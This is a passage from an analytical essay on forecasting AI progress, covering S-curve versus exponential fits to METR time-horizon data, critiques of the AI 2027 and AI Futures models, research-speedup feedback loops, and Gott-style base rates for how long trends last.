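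Whether growth is steady also depends on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans may change for longer tasks. If it does, ability could rise at a constant rate while growth in the time horizon speeds up or slows down.

### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

Moss's saturating curve fits the past about as well as the others because data from the early part of an S-curve contain very little information about where it will end. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain this with the logistic curve, the most common S-curve, which follows the equation

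*y*′ = *ky*(1 − *y*/*L*)

Here *y* is the current level, *y*′ is how fast it is rising, *k* is the initial growth rate and *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is a tiny fraction of *L*, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and *y* grows exponentially at rate *k*. The ceiling affects growth only through the bracket, so it has almost no effect on the early data.

Solving the equation shows that if the curve starts far below its ceiling, its percentage shortfall from a pure exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is therefore small at first, at 1% when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling and 10% when it is at 10%. At half the ceiling, the curve is at half the exponential's value. This is the inflection point, after which the yearly gains shrink.

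Two logistic curves for the time horizon, one with a ceiling of 100 hours and the other with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, both start at six minutes and at first double once per period.

| Periods | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
| 10 | 51 | 93 | 102 |
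| 12 | 80 | 291 | 410 |
| 14 | 94 | 621 | 1,638 |

(Horizons in hours.)

When the lower curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, after almost seven doublings, it is only 9% below the other curve. If individual AI models scatter around the curve by about 30%, the forecaster would need about 36 independent models, all released at that stage, to measure a gap of 10% with a standard error of 5%. METR has only a few dozen from its entire history. She would also need to know *k* exactly, because a slightly lower growth rate produces nearly the same shortfall.

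Biologists have the same problem when they fit growth curves to populations and tissues. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that data from the early and middle stages of logistic growth gave an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) concluded that the early data don't identify the ceiling at all.

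In theory, three perfectly measured points are enough to determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this assumes growth slows in exact proportion to *y*/*L*, which may not be true of real processes. Their example is a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then slows. Before that point, even an infinite number of perfect measurements would be consistent with any higher ceiling. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data still gets a definite ceiling, but its precision comes from the formula she chose.

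S-curves fitted to early data also tend to level off too soon and too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Until the real turning point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of the forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. They therefore suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow sharply once it starts to slow.

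In another simulation, they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points before its turning point. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 trials, the average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. The uncertainty in a single trial was much larger than the error in these averages. Their prior range for the ceiling, from 0 to 2, was also centred on the true value, and a forecaster of AI has no such range to start from.

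Real forecasts have gone wrong in the same way. A peer-reviewed study in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would peak that October with about 14 million infections in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. Although oil is finite, forecasters have wrongly announced an imminent peak in world production for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* adds United Nations projections of birth rates, which repeatedly predicted that a steady decline was about to flatten, and official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly predicted that growth was about to stall. These examples show that knowing a limit exists doesn't help much in predicting when a trend will reach it. They were picked because the forecasts failed, so they can't tell us how often such forecasts fail.

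### An S-curve that had already turned

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 frontier models. METR had considered this shape in its original study and put the turning point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. If an S-curve has that turning point and passes close to METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it levels off at about three and a half hours.

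This S-curve applies to the horizon in minutes, so the horizon's doubling time can only lengthen. Moss's S-curve instead applies to ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, so the doubling time can shorten for a while before growth stops.

They presented the result as a warning about existing forecasts rather than a forecast of their own. They accepted that continued exponential growth is plausible, and thought the data alone couldn't rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. But they argued that the S-curve fit the record better than METR's exponential did. That comparison depends on how one measures the errors.

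METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that minimised the squared errors in minutes. If a curve predicts twice the true horizon for three models, all three errors are the same size in logarithms, but in minutes the error is larger for models with longer horizons.

| Model | Horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
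| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 81 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes | about 30,000 | 1 |

When a curve is fitted to time horizons in minutes, an error of a given percentage for the newest model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counts about 370 times as much as the same percentage error for GPT-4o and 27 million times as much as for GPT-2. The curve could give GPT-2 a horizon of over three minutes, a hundred times too long, and be penalized no more than for missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 2%. The last few models therefore determine the curve's shape almost entirely, whereas a fit to the logarithms of the horizons weights every model equally.

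Fitting a trend to the logarithms of METR's horizons suits the measurement errors better than fitting it in minutes, which would be right if METR measured every horizon to within the same number of minutes. The errors are closer to proportional and are largest for the newest models, so a fit in minutes gives by far the most weight to the values METR knows least precisely. A forecaster who distrusts the old estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 can drop them and still fit in logarithms.

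The last few models also made progress appear to slow. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about every 135 days. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it rose only from 137 to 173 minutes, which is one doubling in about ten months. But the data did not include Claude Opus 4.5, also released in November 2025, which METR (2026) put at 289 minutes. The midpoint between the two November models is 231 minutes, almost exactly where the earlier pace would have led. The apparent slowdown depended heavily on which of these two models was in the data.

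Ge and colleagues report mean squared errors for five fits. The error is 27 for the simple S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which means they are typically off by about 5 and 18 minutes. The other three fits use versions of a more complex model that multiplies two components. When both components are exponential, the error is 2,875.

That last number shows that the comparison is unreliable. The version with two exponentials can reproduce METR's curve by setting the second component close to zero, so in a fair comparison its error could hardly be larger. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks but scored it in minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that all the curves were scored on the data used to fit them.

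### What the next models ruled out

According to Astral Codex Ten, the next AI model released after the analysis was far above the S-curve. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours.

No single estimate was decisive. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which includes a ceiling of three and a half hours. METR measured Opus 4.6 on an enlarged task suite, where GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the old one. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about five and a half hours. That is less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 but close to the lowest recalculated value, 5 hours 20 minutes.

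Claude Mythos Preview followed in the spring with an 80% horizon of four hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so the model's 50% horizon should be around 20 hours. Three releases in a row have now been above the simple S-curve with a turning point in June 2025, two of them by a wide margin, so that curve is no longer credible.

These releases don't confirm METR's seven-month trend either. Extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that trend reaches about four hours by February 2026, or six after the adjustment for the new suite. The 12-hour estimate was well above both. The releases also don't rule out Moss's saturating curve, because its ceiling can lie anywhere above the latest model's estimate.

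### Growth that depends on breakthroughs

Ge and colleagues based their main argument on the more complex model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying language model can do:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability comes from model size, data and ordinary training. Reasoning ability is set to zero for AI models that had no reasoning training. In the preferred version, both follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. As base ability levels off, reasoning ability drives further growth, so total ability can look like one continuous exponential.

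The fitted turning point for base ability is 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning models appeared, and the one for reasoning is 6 June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten.

They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced turning points. The product grows exponentially at first, keeps growing between the first and last turning points, and then levels off. With three curves, the growth rate starts at three times that of a single curve. It falls to about twice that rate when the first curve levels off, to the single rate when the second does, and to zero after the third.

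In this simplified version, percentage growth can only slow down, because all the technologies are present from the start. In METR's record, it has sped up since 2024. The model fitted to the data allows for this, because reasoning adds to the total only once it exists. So the theorem explains how growth ends when no new technologies arrive, but it doesn't explain the steady or accelerating growth seen so far, which requires new ones to keep arriving.

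The forecast of a plateau from mid-2026 now looks doubtful. An S-curve's growth rate has already halved by its turning point, so if the forecast were right, doubling times should have become clearly longer by late 2026. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, and Anthropic's internal models kept improving quickly into October. But that estimate also covers months before June, and METR changed its tasks again, so a slowdown that began in the summer might not show yet.

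Ge and colleagues make the broader claim that progress will level off unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. Continued growth would not refute this claim, because someone who holds it can attribute any further growth to a new breakthrough, such as AI systems that speed up AI research. To make the claim testable, she would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much growth existing methods can still provide.

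The history of aviation shows that the replacements can stop. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of engine. Each improved quickly, reached its limit and was replaced by a better one, until ramjets reached theirs at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record still stands. An engineer who understood ramjets could have predicted their limit, and an economist might have foreseen that no one would fund the next engine, but a forecaster who had only the speeds would have had reason to expect another generation.

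Ge and colleagues leave the question of the next breakthrough to people who know the field. They say METR's record contains only one shift from an old technology to a new one, which is too few to estimate how long the next will take.

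## Does modelling the causes of progress make up for missing data?

A causal model forecasts AI progress from its causes, such as computing power, researchers and better training methods, not just from past results. Some of these inputs have much longer records than AI capabilities do. METR's time-horizon data starts with GPT-2 in 2019, but Ray Kurzweil had decades of data on the falling cost of computation when he predicted in 1999 human-level AI for 2029.

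A causal model can also predict a change that no past result shows. One example is the argument that growth from reinforcement learning must slow, which the philosopher Toby Ord quantified in October 2025. He estimated that developers had increased the computation they use for this training about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of a model. Another million-fold increase would multiply the cost by a million, which nobody can afford. A forecaster could not infer this limit from a chart of time horizons, though Ord's argument doesn't show when to expect the slowdown.

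### Forecasting from the human brain

Trends are least useful for tasks that AI can't do at all. If every model so far has scored zero, as in METR's test of designing evaluations, extending the trend predicts that future models will too. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI already does at some minimal level. For other tasks, he thinks forecasters should reason from how hard the task is and what resources it requires.

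He gives several examples of experts who expected future AI to be a better version of the AI they knew. In their 2013 study of which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that a programmer must be able to write down rules for a task. Deep learning soon removed that requirement. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do mentions neither programming nor mathematics. These examples are a good reason not to assume that AI will keep its present range of abilities. They are weaker evidence against forecasts based on time horizons, because none of these experts extended a measured trend.

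Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do these tasks. The brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30. A network that learns as efficiently should therefore need about 10²⁴ operations of training, which frontier models passed around 2023. Developers still lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one, and thermodynamics implies that its search took far fewer than 10⁴⁵ useful operations.

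Erdil estimates that developers have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations so far, and expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He then spreads the probability of finding the algorithm evenly over the remaining powers of ten. If the total is already 10³⁰, fifteen remain, and a thousandfold increase covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but thinks the true probability of human-level AI by 2030 is well above that, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

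Erdil's forecast uses no capability data, but it depends heavily on the upper limit for the number of operations the search needs. Lowering that limit to 10⁴⁰ raises the 20% to 30%, and lowering it to 10³⁵ raises it to 60%. Physics supplies an upper limit, but nobody has measured how far below it the true number lies, so the forecast avoids the need for a trend but relies on another unknown. Spreading the probability evenly is also an assumption.

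### The AI 2027 model and its critic

Other causal forecasts begin with a measured trend and add a mechanism that changes it. The best known comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group used an accompanying model to estimate when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

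One version started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% of the weight to steady doubling and another 40% to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doublings on that curve take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then.

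A computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique in June 2025 after reading the model's code. He showed that the 45-month limit doesn't depend on where the curve starts. Another reader had lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. The model also used a single value for the 10%, with no range of uncertainty, even though it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

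He found a similar problem in the part of the model that represents AI's help with research. When he ran it backwards, it implied that the pace of research had risen by more than half since 2022. Elsewhere in the same document, one of the forecasters had estimated that AI had sped up research by between 3% and 30%.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He accepted several points and promised to correct the write-up, and his revised model put a range on the 10% figure. He also agreed to drop the argument that the shrinking delay between training and release supported faster growth, after titotal pointed out that it supported slower growth. They still disagreed about method. Lifland and his co-authors preferred another version of their model, in which they estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks and how long the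 remaining gaps would take to close. titotal thought this version was worse, because it ran the same time-horizon calculation from a later starting point and added more guesses.

His criticisms of the curve and the code seem right, and Lifland conceded much of this. They show that the calculation gave little support for 2027, but they don't show that 2027 was a bad guess.

### The December 2025 model

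AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier work with a single model that covers progress from automated coding to superintelligence. It predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI then takes over research taste, the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The last stage is a feedback loop in which AI researchers build better AI researchers. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. One author estimates that effective compute increased 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

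To estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, the authors used METR's time horizons. This takes a starting horizon, a present doubling time *T*, the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and a number they call the doubling difficulty growth factor, *g*. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, each doubling of the horizon takes *g* times as long as the last, and *N* doublings take

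time = *T*(1 − *g*ᴺ)/(1 − *g*)

When *g* is 1, the doubling time is constant and the total is *T* times *N*. Growth is superexponential when *g* is below 1 and slows down when *g* is above 1.

One author used a median doubling time *T* of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend, partly to allow for arguments like Ord's that the recent pace is temporary. In comparing growth curves, Moss set the required time horizon at 125 working years. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, almost 16 doublings short of that.

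| *g* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15% shorter | 2028 |
| 0.9 | 10% shorter | 2029 |
| 1 | Same length | 2033 |
| 1.1 | 10% longer | 2041 |
| 1.15 | 15% longer | 2050 |

(A simplified calculation that leaves out AI's help with research.)

Kwa found the same sensitivity in the full model, where changing *g* alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. A member of the AI Futures team replied that with a different author's settings, a *g* of 1 gave 2035, and that the date could be later than 2050 because growth can also slow down in the model.

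The record contains very little information about *g*. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the horizon doubled about four times in eighteen months. If each of those doublings had taken 10% less time than the last, the horizon halfway through would have been about 14% shorter than under steady doubling, which is well within METR's uncertainty about a single model. But shortening each doubling by the same 10% moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder three and a half years earlier. The present doubling time is much better known, and changing it by 10%, more than ErnestScribbler found in any variation, shifts the 2033 date by only about nine months.

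Kwa sees a good argument that *g* must eventually fall below 1. An AI that can do everything people can do should have no upper limit on the length of its tasks, and steady doubling would never make that length infinite. But the argument doesn't establish when growth would start to steepen, or by how much. titotal doubted the related claim that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires less new skill than going from one day to two, because language models learn from examples and far fewer examples exist of long projects.

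### How long a horizon is long enough?

The forecasters behind AI 2027 also disagreed about the horizon AI would need. Lifland set it at ten years and a co-author set it at a month and a half, both at 80% reliability. Lifland's threshold is 80 times longer, a gap of more than six doublings, which would take almost three years at 5.5 months each.

More recent evidence makes the threshold harder to choose. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected them to be about four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The same AI's horizon can therefore vary 40- to 60-fold depending on the work. Redwood Research found no sign that the gap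 between METR's tasks and internal work was growing quickly, but Naam thinks the gap is much larger and widening.

By August 2026, the AI Futures team had reached similar conclusions about its own method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that using time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They couldn't tell which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and experts disagreed strongly about how quickly growth would steepen.

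They added two ways to set the requirement, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, and preferred coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so an uplift of 1 means no effect. The forecaster subtracts 1 to get the gain, estimates how quickly the gain doubles, and extends that trend to the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5. A tenfold uplift is a gain of 9, which is a little over four doublings away, or about two years if the gain doubles every six months.

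Uplift is a more suitable input to the model than a time horizon, because it describes AI's effect on research directly. But the forecaster still has to choose a threshold with little to guide her, and choosing 50 instead of 10 would add 15 months in this example. The available measurements of uplift, such as Anthropic's Slack polls, are also poor. A better estimate would require records of how much time people spend giving instructions to AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

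The August update made the team's forecasts slightly shorter and left the authors somewhat more confident in them.

### When AI's help compounds

In every version of the model, better AI speeds up research, and the long-range forecast depends on whether the gains compound or fade. But each improvement tends to require more research than the last, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. If each doubling of AI's ability makes research *s* times as fast, and the next doubling requires *k* times as much research, then each doubling takes *k*/*s* times as long as the one before.

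| *s* | *k* | Length of successive doublings, in months | Five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4, 29.3 | 8 years 2 months |
| 1 (no help) | 1.5 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5, 60.8 | 13 years 2 months |

(An illustration in which the supply of chips and human researchers stays fixed.)

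The gains compound if *s* is larger than *k* and fade if it is smaller. With an *s* of 1.2 and a *k* of 1.5, AI saves five years over the five doublings, but progress still slows. Evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that the process can sustain itself.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that these feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's later assessment of Anthropic attributed most of a roughly doubled pace to AI. This shows that AI's help had become large, but not that the loops had become self-sustaining, because Anthropic's chips and staff were growing as well. METR ruled out only that Anthropic's training compute had started to grow faster than before. If outside resources also multiply research by 1.5 during the first doubling, an *s* of 1.2 and a *k* of 1.5 make the next doubling 17% shorter instead of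 25% longer. Progress would then accelerate for a while without a self-sustaining loop. As the doublings get shorter, less new hardware arrives during each one, and the acceleration weakens.

So METR's finding and Cunningham and colleagues' judgement can both be right. To decide between them, a forecaster would need to know *s* and *k* separately, but the overall pace of progress shows only the combined effect of *s*, *k* and growing resources.

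### The November 2026 update

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures team revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors now expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

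The authors calculate from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about a doubled pace divided by the 1.2 times that Anthropic would manage without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The December 2025 model had moved its dates later because the authors expected less help from AI at this stage, so this evidence undermined one of their main corrections to AI 2027.

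They then made new forecasts in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
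| Keep only the model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on the same recent acceleration at one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The final method, which gives the earliest date, starts from the old model. The team ran that model with many combinations of parameters and discarded every run that didn't match the estimated speed-up. When they also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

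Filtering here treats a very uncertain number as exact, though it is a reasonable way to update a model in general. If the low end of METR's range is right, AI makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast as it would be without AI, and there is no longer a good reason to discard most of the old runs.

Suppose METR's findings are ten times as likely if AI has sped up progress by at least 1.7 times as they are if it hasn't. A forecaster who trusted the August model would then raise her probability of such a speedup from 4% to 29%. If 29% seems too low to her, she has lost confidence in the model and has less reason to rely on its surviving runs. The authors call their search for what went wrong highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

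In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026, which someone could check. METR's failed evaluation designs are some evidence against this, though they came from public models, and Anthropic's internal models may be better.

A forecaster who extends the speed-up itself has only two values, 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November. If she assumes that the speed-up grows by a constant ratio every six months, it reaches 3.4 in November 2027. If she assumes that the gain above 1 grows by a constant ratio, as the team does for coding uplift, it reaches 9.6. The two values can't show whether the acceleration will compound. If it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

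Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He thinks some people are overreacting to the exact points on Anthropic's graph after failing to react to earlier signs. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among the people most worried about AI, the consensus is that extreme risks are a few years away.

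Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to progress is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, while Naam finds that AI's ability to do long research tasks inside OpenAI is far behind it. Both could be true if AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, as METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest. In that case, the scenario is wrong about how AI's ability to work alone relates to how much it helps, and a model tuned to match one of these measures will be wrong about the other.

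### Which parameters can anyone measure?

The main objection to causal models is that they have many parameters and little data to estimate them. A trend line needs only a starting point and a slope, and METR's record provides usable estimates of both. titotal counted nine parameters in the simpler version of the AI 2027 model and about five more in the other, and few of them came from measurements. Adding a mechanism of unknown strength to a forecast can make its range of dates wider than the trend line's.

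This is a good reason to distrust a precise date from such a model, but a weaker reason to go back to extending a trend line. Anyone who extends the line also assumes that *g* is 1 and that AI's help won't change the pace. The line gives a narrower range because it leaves out these uncertainties.

A causal model adds information only if researchers can measure its parameters separately from the trend it is meant to explain. They can do this for some parameters. A company could randomly assign research tasks to staff with and without AI, and repeat the experiment with each new AI model to learn how *s* changes. It could estimate *k* by comparing the growth of its research effort with the progress that followed, using data from the years before AI helped much. But nobody can measure *g* for year-long tasks this way until AI systems can attempt them.

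Part of the data shortage comes from secrecy, because AI companies hold most of the relevant records. That part could end sooner than the shortage of past data. Mother Jones quoted a sceptic who complained that METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Errors in causal models can also show up sooner than errors in trend lines, which helps in deciding how far to trust them. A forecast for 2030 normally can't be scored until 2030, but the August model also predicted how much AI would be speeding up research in November, and METR's estimate revealed a possible error within three months. The filtered model can also be tested early, since it gives a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027.

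## What can base rates say when the series is short?

A forecaster who distrusts both trend lines and causal models can look outside AI and ask, for example, how long ambitious research projects usually take. The answer is a base rate, which is how often something happens in a group of similar cases, called a reference class. The formula for forecast error assumes that the drift stays constant. Base rates could also indicate how often it changes, which a handful of recent data points can't show.

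### A trend lasts about as long again

The simplest base rate requires only the age of the trend. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used it in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) to estimate how long humanity will survive. He assumed that we aren't observing a trend at a special time, so we are equally likely to be at any point in its life.

Suppose that a trend is *t* years old and will last *T* years in total. The fraction of its life that has passed, *t*/*T*, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next *x* years if *T* is less than *t* + *x*, or in other words if *t*/*T* is greater than *t*/(*t* + *x*). The chance of that is 1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*), which simplifies to

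P(ends within *x* years) = *x*/(*t* + *x*)

When *x* equals *t*, the chance is 50%, so the median forecast is that the trend will last as long again as it already has. Many people call this Lindy's law.

In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a default formula for anyone who doesn't trust the detailed models of AI progress. The chance that a trend ends within a given period is the length of that period divided by the sum of that period and the trend's current age. He applies the same formula to a geyser, using the time since its last eruption. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is extremely unlikely. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the chance is 60/(10 + 60), or 86%. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. Its chance of ending within two years was therefore 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

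The formula gives very wide forecasts. Its 95% interval for the remaining life runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times the present age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is nine weeks to 273 years.

The result also depends on whether "as long again" refers to the median or the mean. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years on average, but in this formula seven years is the median. The mean is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) instead defines the law by the mean, with expected remaining life proportional to age. If expected remaining life equals age, a trend of age *t* lasts another *x* years with a probability of *t*/(*t* + *x*) squared, and the seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years.

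### Which trend, and since when?

The formula needs a starting date, and there are several candidates. These are the results as of December 2026.

| Start of the present trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years | Even chance of ending by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.8 years | 20% | Autumn 2034 |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 2.2 years | 48% | Early 2029 |
| Speed-up at Anthropic, October 2025 | just over 1.1 years | 64% | Early 2028 |

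Alexander's rule uses the time since a trend last changed shape. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, that time should be counted from September 2024, and the rule gives a chance of 48%, more than twice his figure. If METR is right about Anthropic and the rest of the industry is following, it should be counted from October 2025.

To use the rule, the forecaster has to decide whether the latest few models began a new trend. Her forecast therefore still depends on how she reads those models, which the rule was supposed to avoid. Even for the first speed-up, Epoch AI's two measures gave dates six months apart.

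A forecaster can avoid some confusion by saying what would count as the end of a trend. She can consistently give a 20% chance that AI stops improving exponentially and a 64% chance that it departs from the past year's pace, because a narrowly defined trend ends more easily than a broad one.

The present pace can also end because progress speeds up, as it did at both of the recent starting dates in the table. The 64% chance that the pace ends therefore covers both speed-ups and slowdowns. A forecaster who thinks the two are equally likely should give 32% to each. Gott's formula doesn't give the direction or size of the change.

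Unlike a trend line, it does give her a rough chance that the drift will change during the forecast period. For a 2.2-year-old trend, the chance that it ends in the next quarter is 0.25/(2.2 + 0.25), or 10%. The earlier illustration of future breaks assumed a chance of only one in 24, or 4%, and even that nearly doubled the expected squared error of a forecast eight quarters ahead.

### Dogs, world leaders and time scales

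Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's derivation works only when the age is unknown. If we pick trends in progress at random, about half of them will be in the first half of their lives, so the formula is correct for the whole collection. But once we learn that a trend is seven years old, only trends that reach that age are relevant, and their future depends on how long such trends usually last. If *S*(*T*) is the share that last at least *T* years, then

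P(ends within *x* years) = 1 − *S*(*t* + *x*)/*S*(*t*)

This matches Gott's formula only if *S*(*T*) is proportional to 1/*T*, so that half as many trends last twice as long. Caves accepts that assumption when the forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale, but in most human affairs she can. For example, Gott's formula gives a 60-year-old an even chance of living to 120 because it ignores how long people usually live.

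In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department. Six were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of these six, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008, before any had doubled its age.

The formula did much better in a test Gott reports in *Space Longevity*. Its 95% intervals were correct for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993, with one case still undecided. But this sample included leaders at every stage of their time in office, and Caves agrees that the formula works for such a sample. Someone applying it to AI has a single trend of known age, so her position is closer to that of someone betting on an old dog.

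AI progress also has some identifiable time scales, set by developers' budgets and by how fast they can build data centres. A forecaster who trusts estimates of these time scales should use them instead of Gott's formula.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a better reason to expect older trends to last longer. He shows that the pattern appears even when a trend's risk of ending is the same every year, as long as we don't know what that risk is. Suppose that half of all new trends have a 50% chance of ending each year and the other half have a 5% chance. A new trend then has a 27.5% chance of ending in its first year. A trend that has lasted five years is almost certainly one of the durable kind, so its chance of ending in the next year is only 7%, even though neither kind becomes more durable with age. The forecaster again needs a reference class, because how much a trend's survival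 should reassure her depends on which kinds of trend exist and how common each is. Ord notes that experiments have confirmed the Lindy effect for some categories of things and not for others.

### Counting years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used similar reasoning to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He treated each year of AI research since 1956, when the field began, as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing AGI.

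He first tried Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after *n* failures, the next trial has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. By 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, each counted as a failure, so the chance for the next year was 1/66 and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%. Gott's formula, 16/(64 + 16), also gives 20%.

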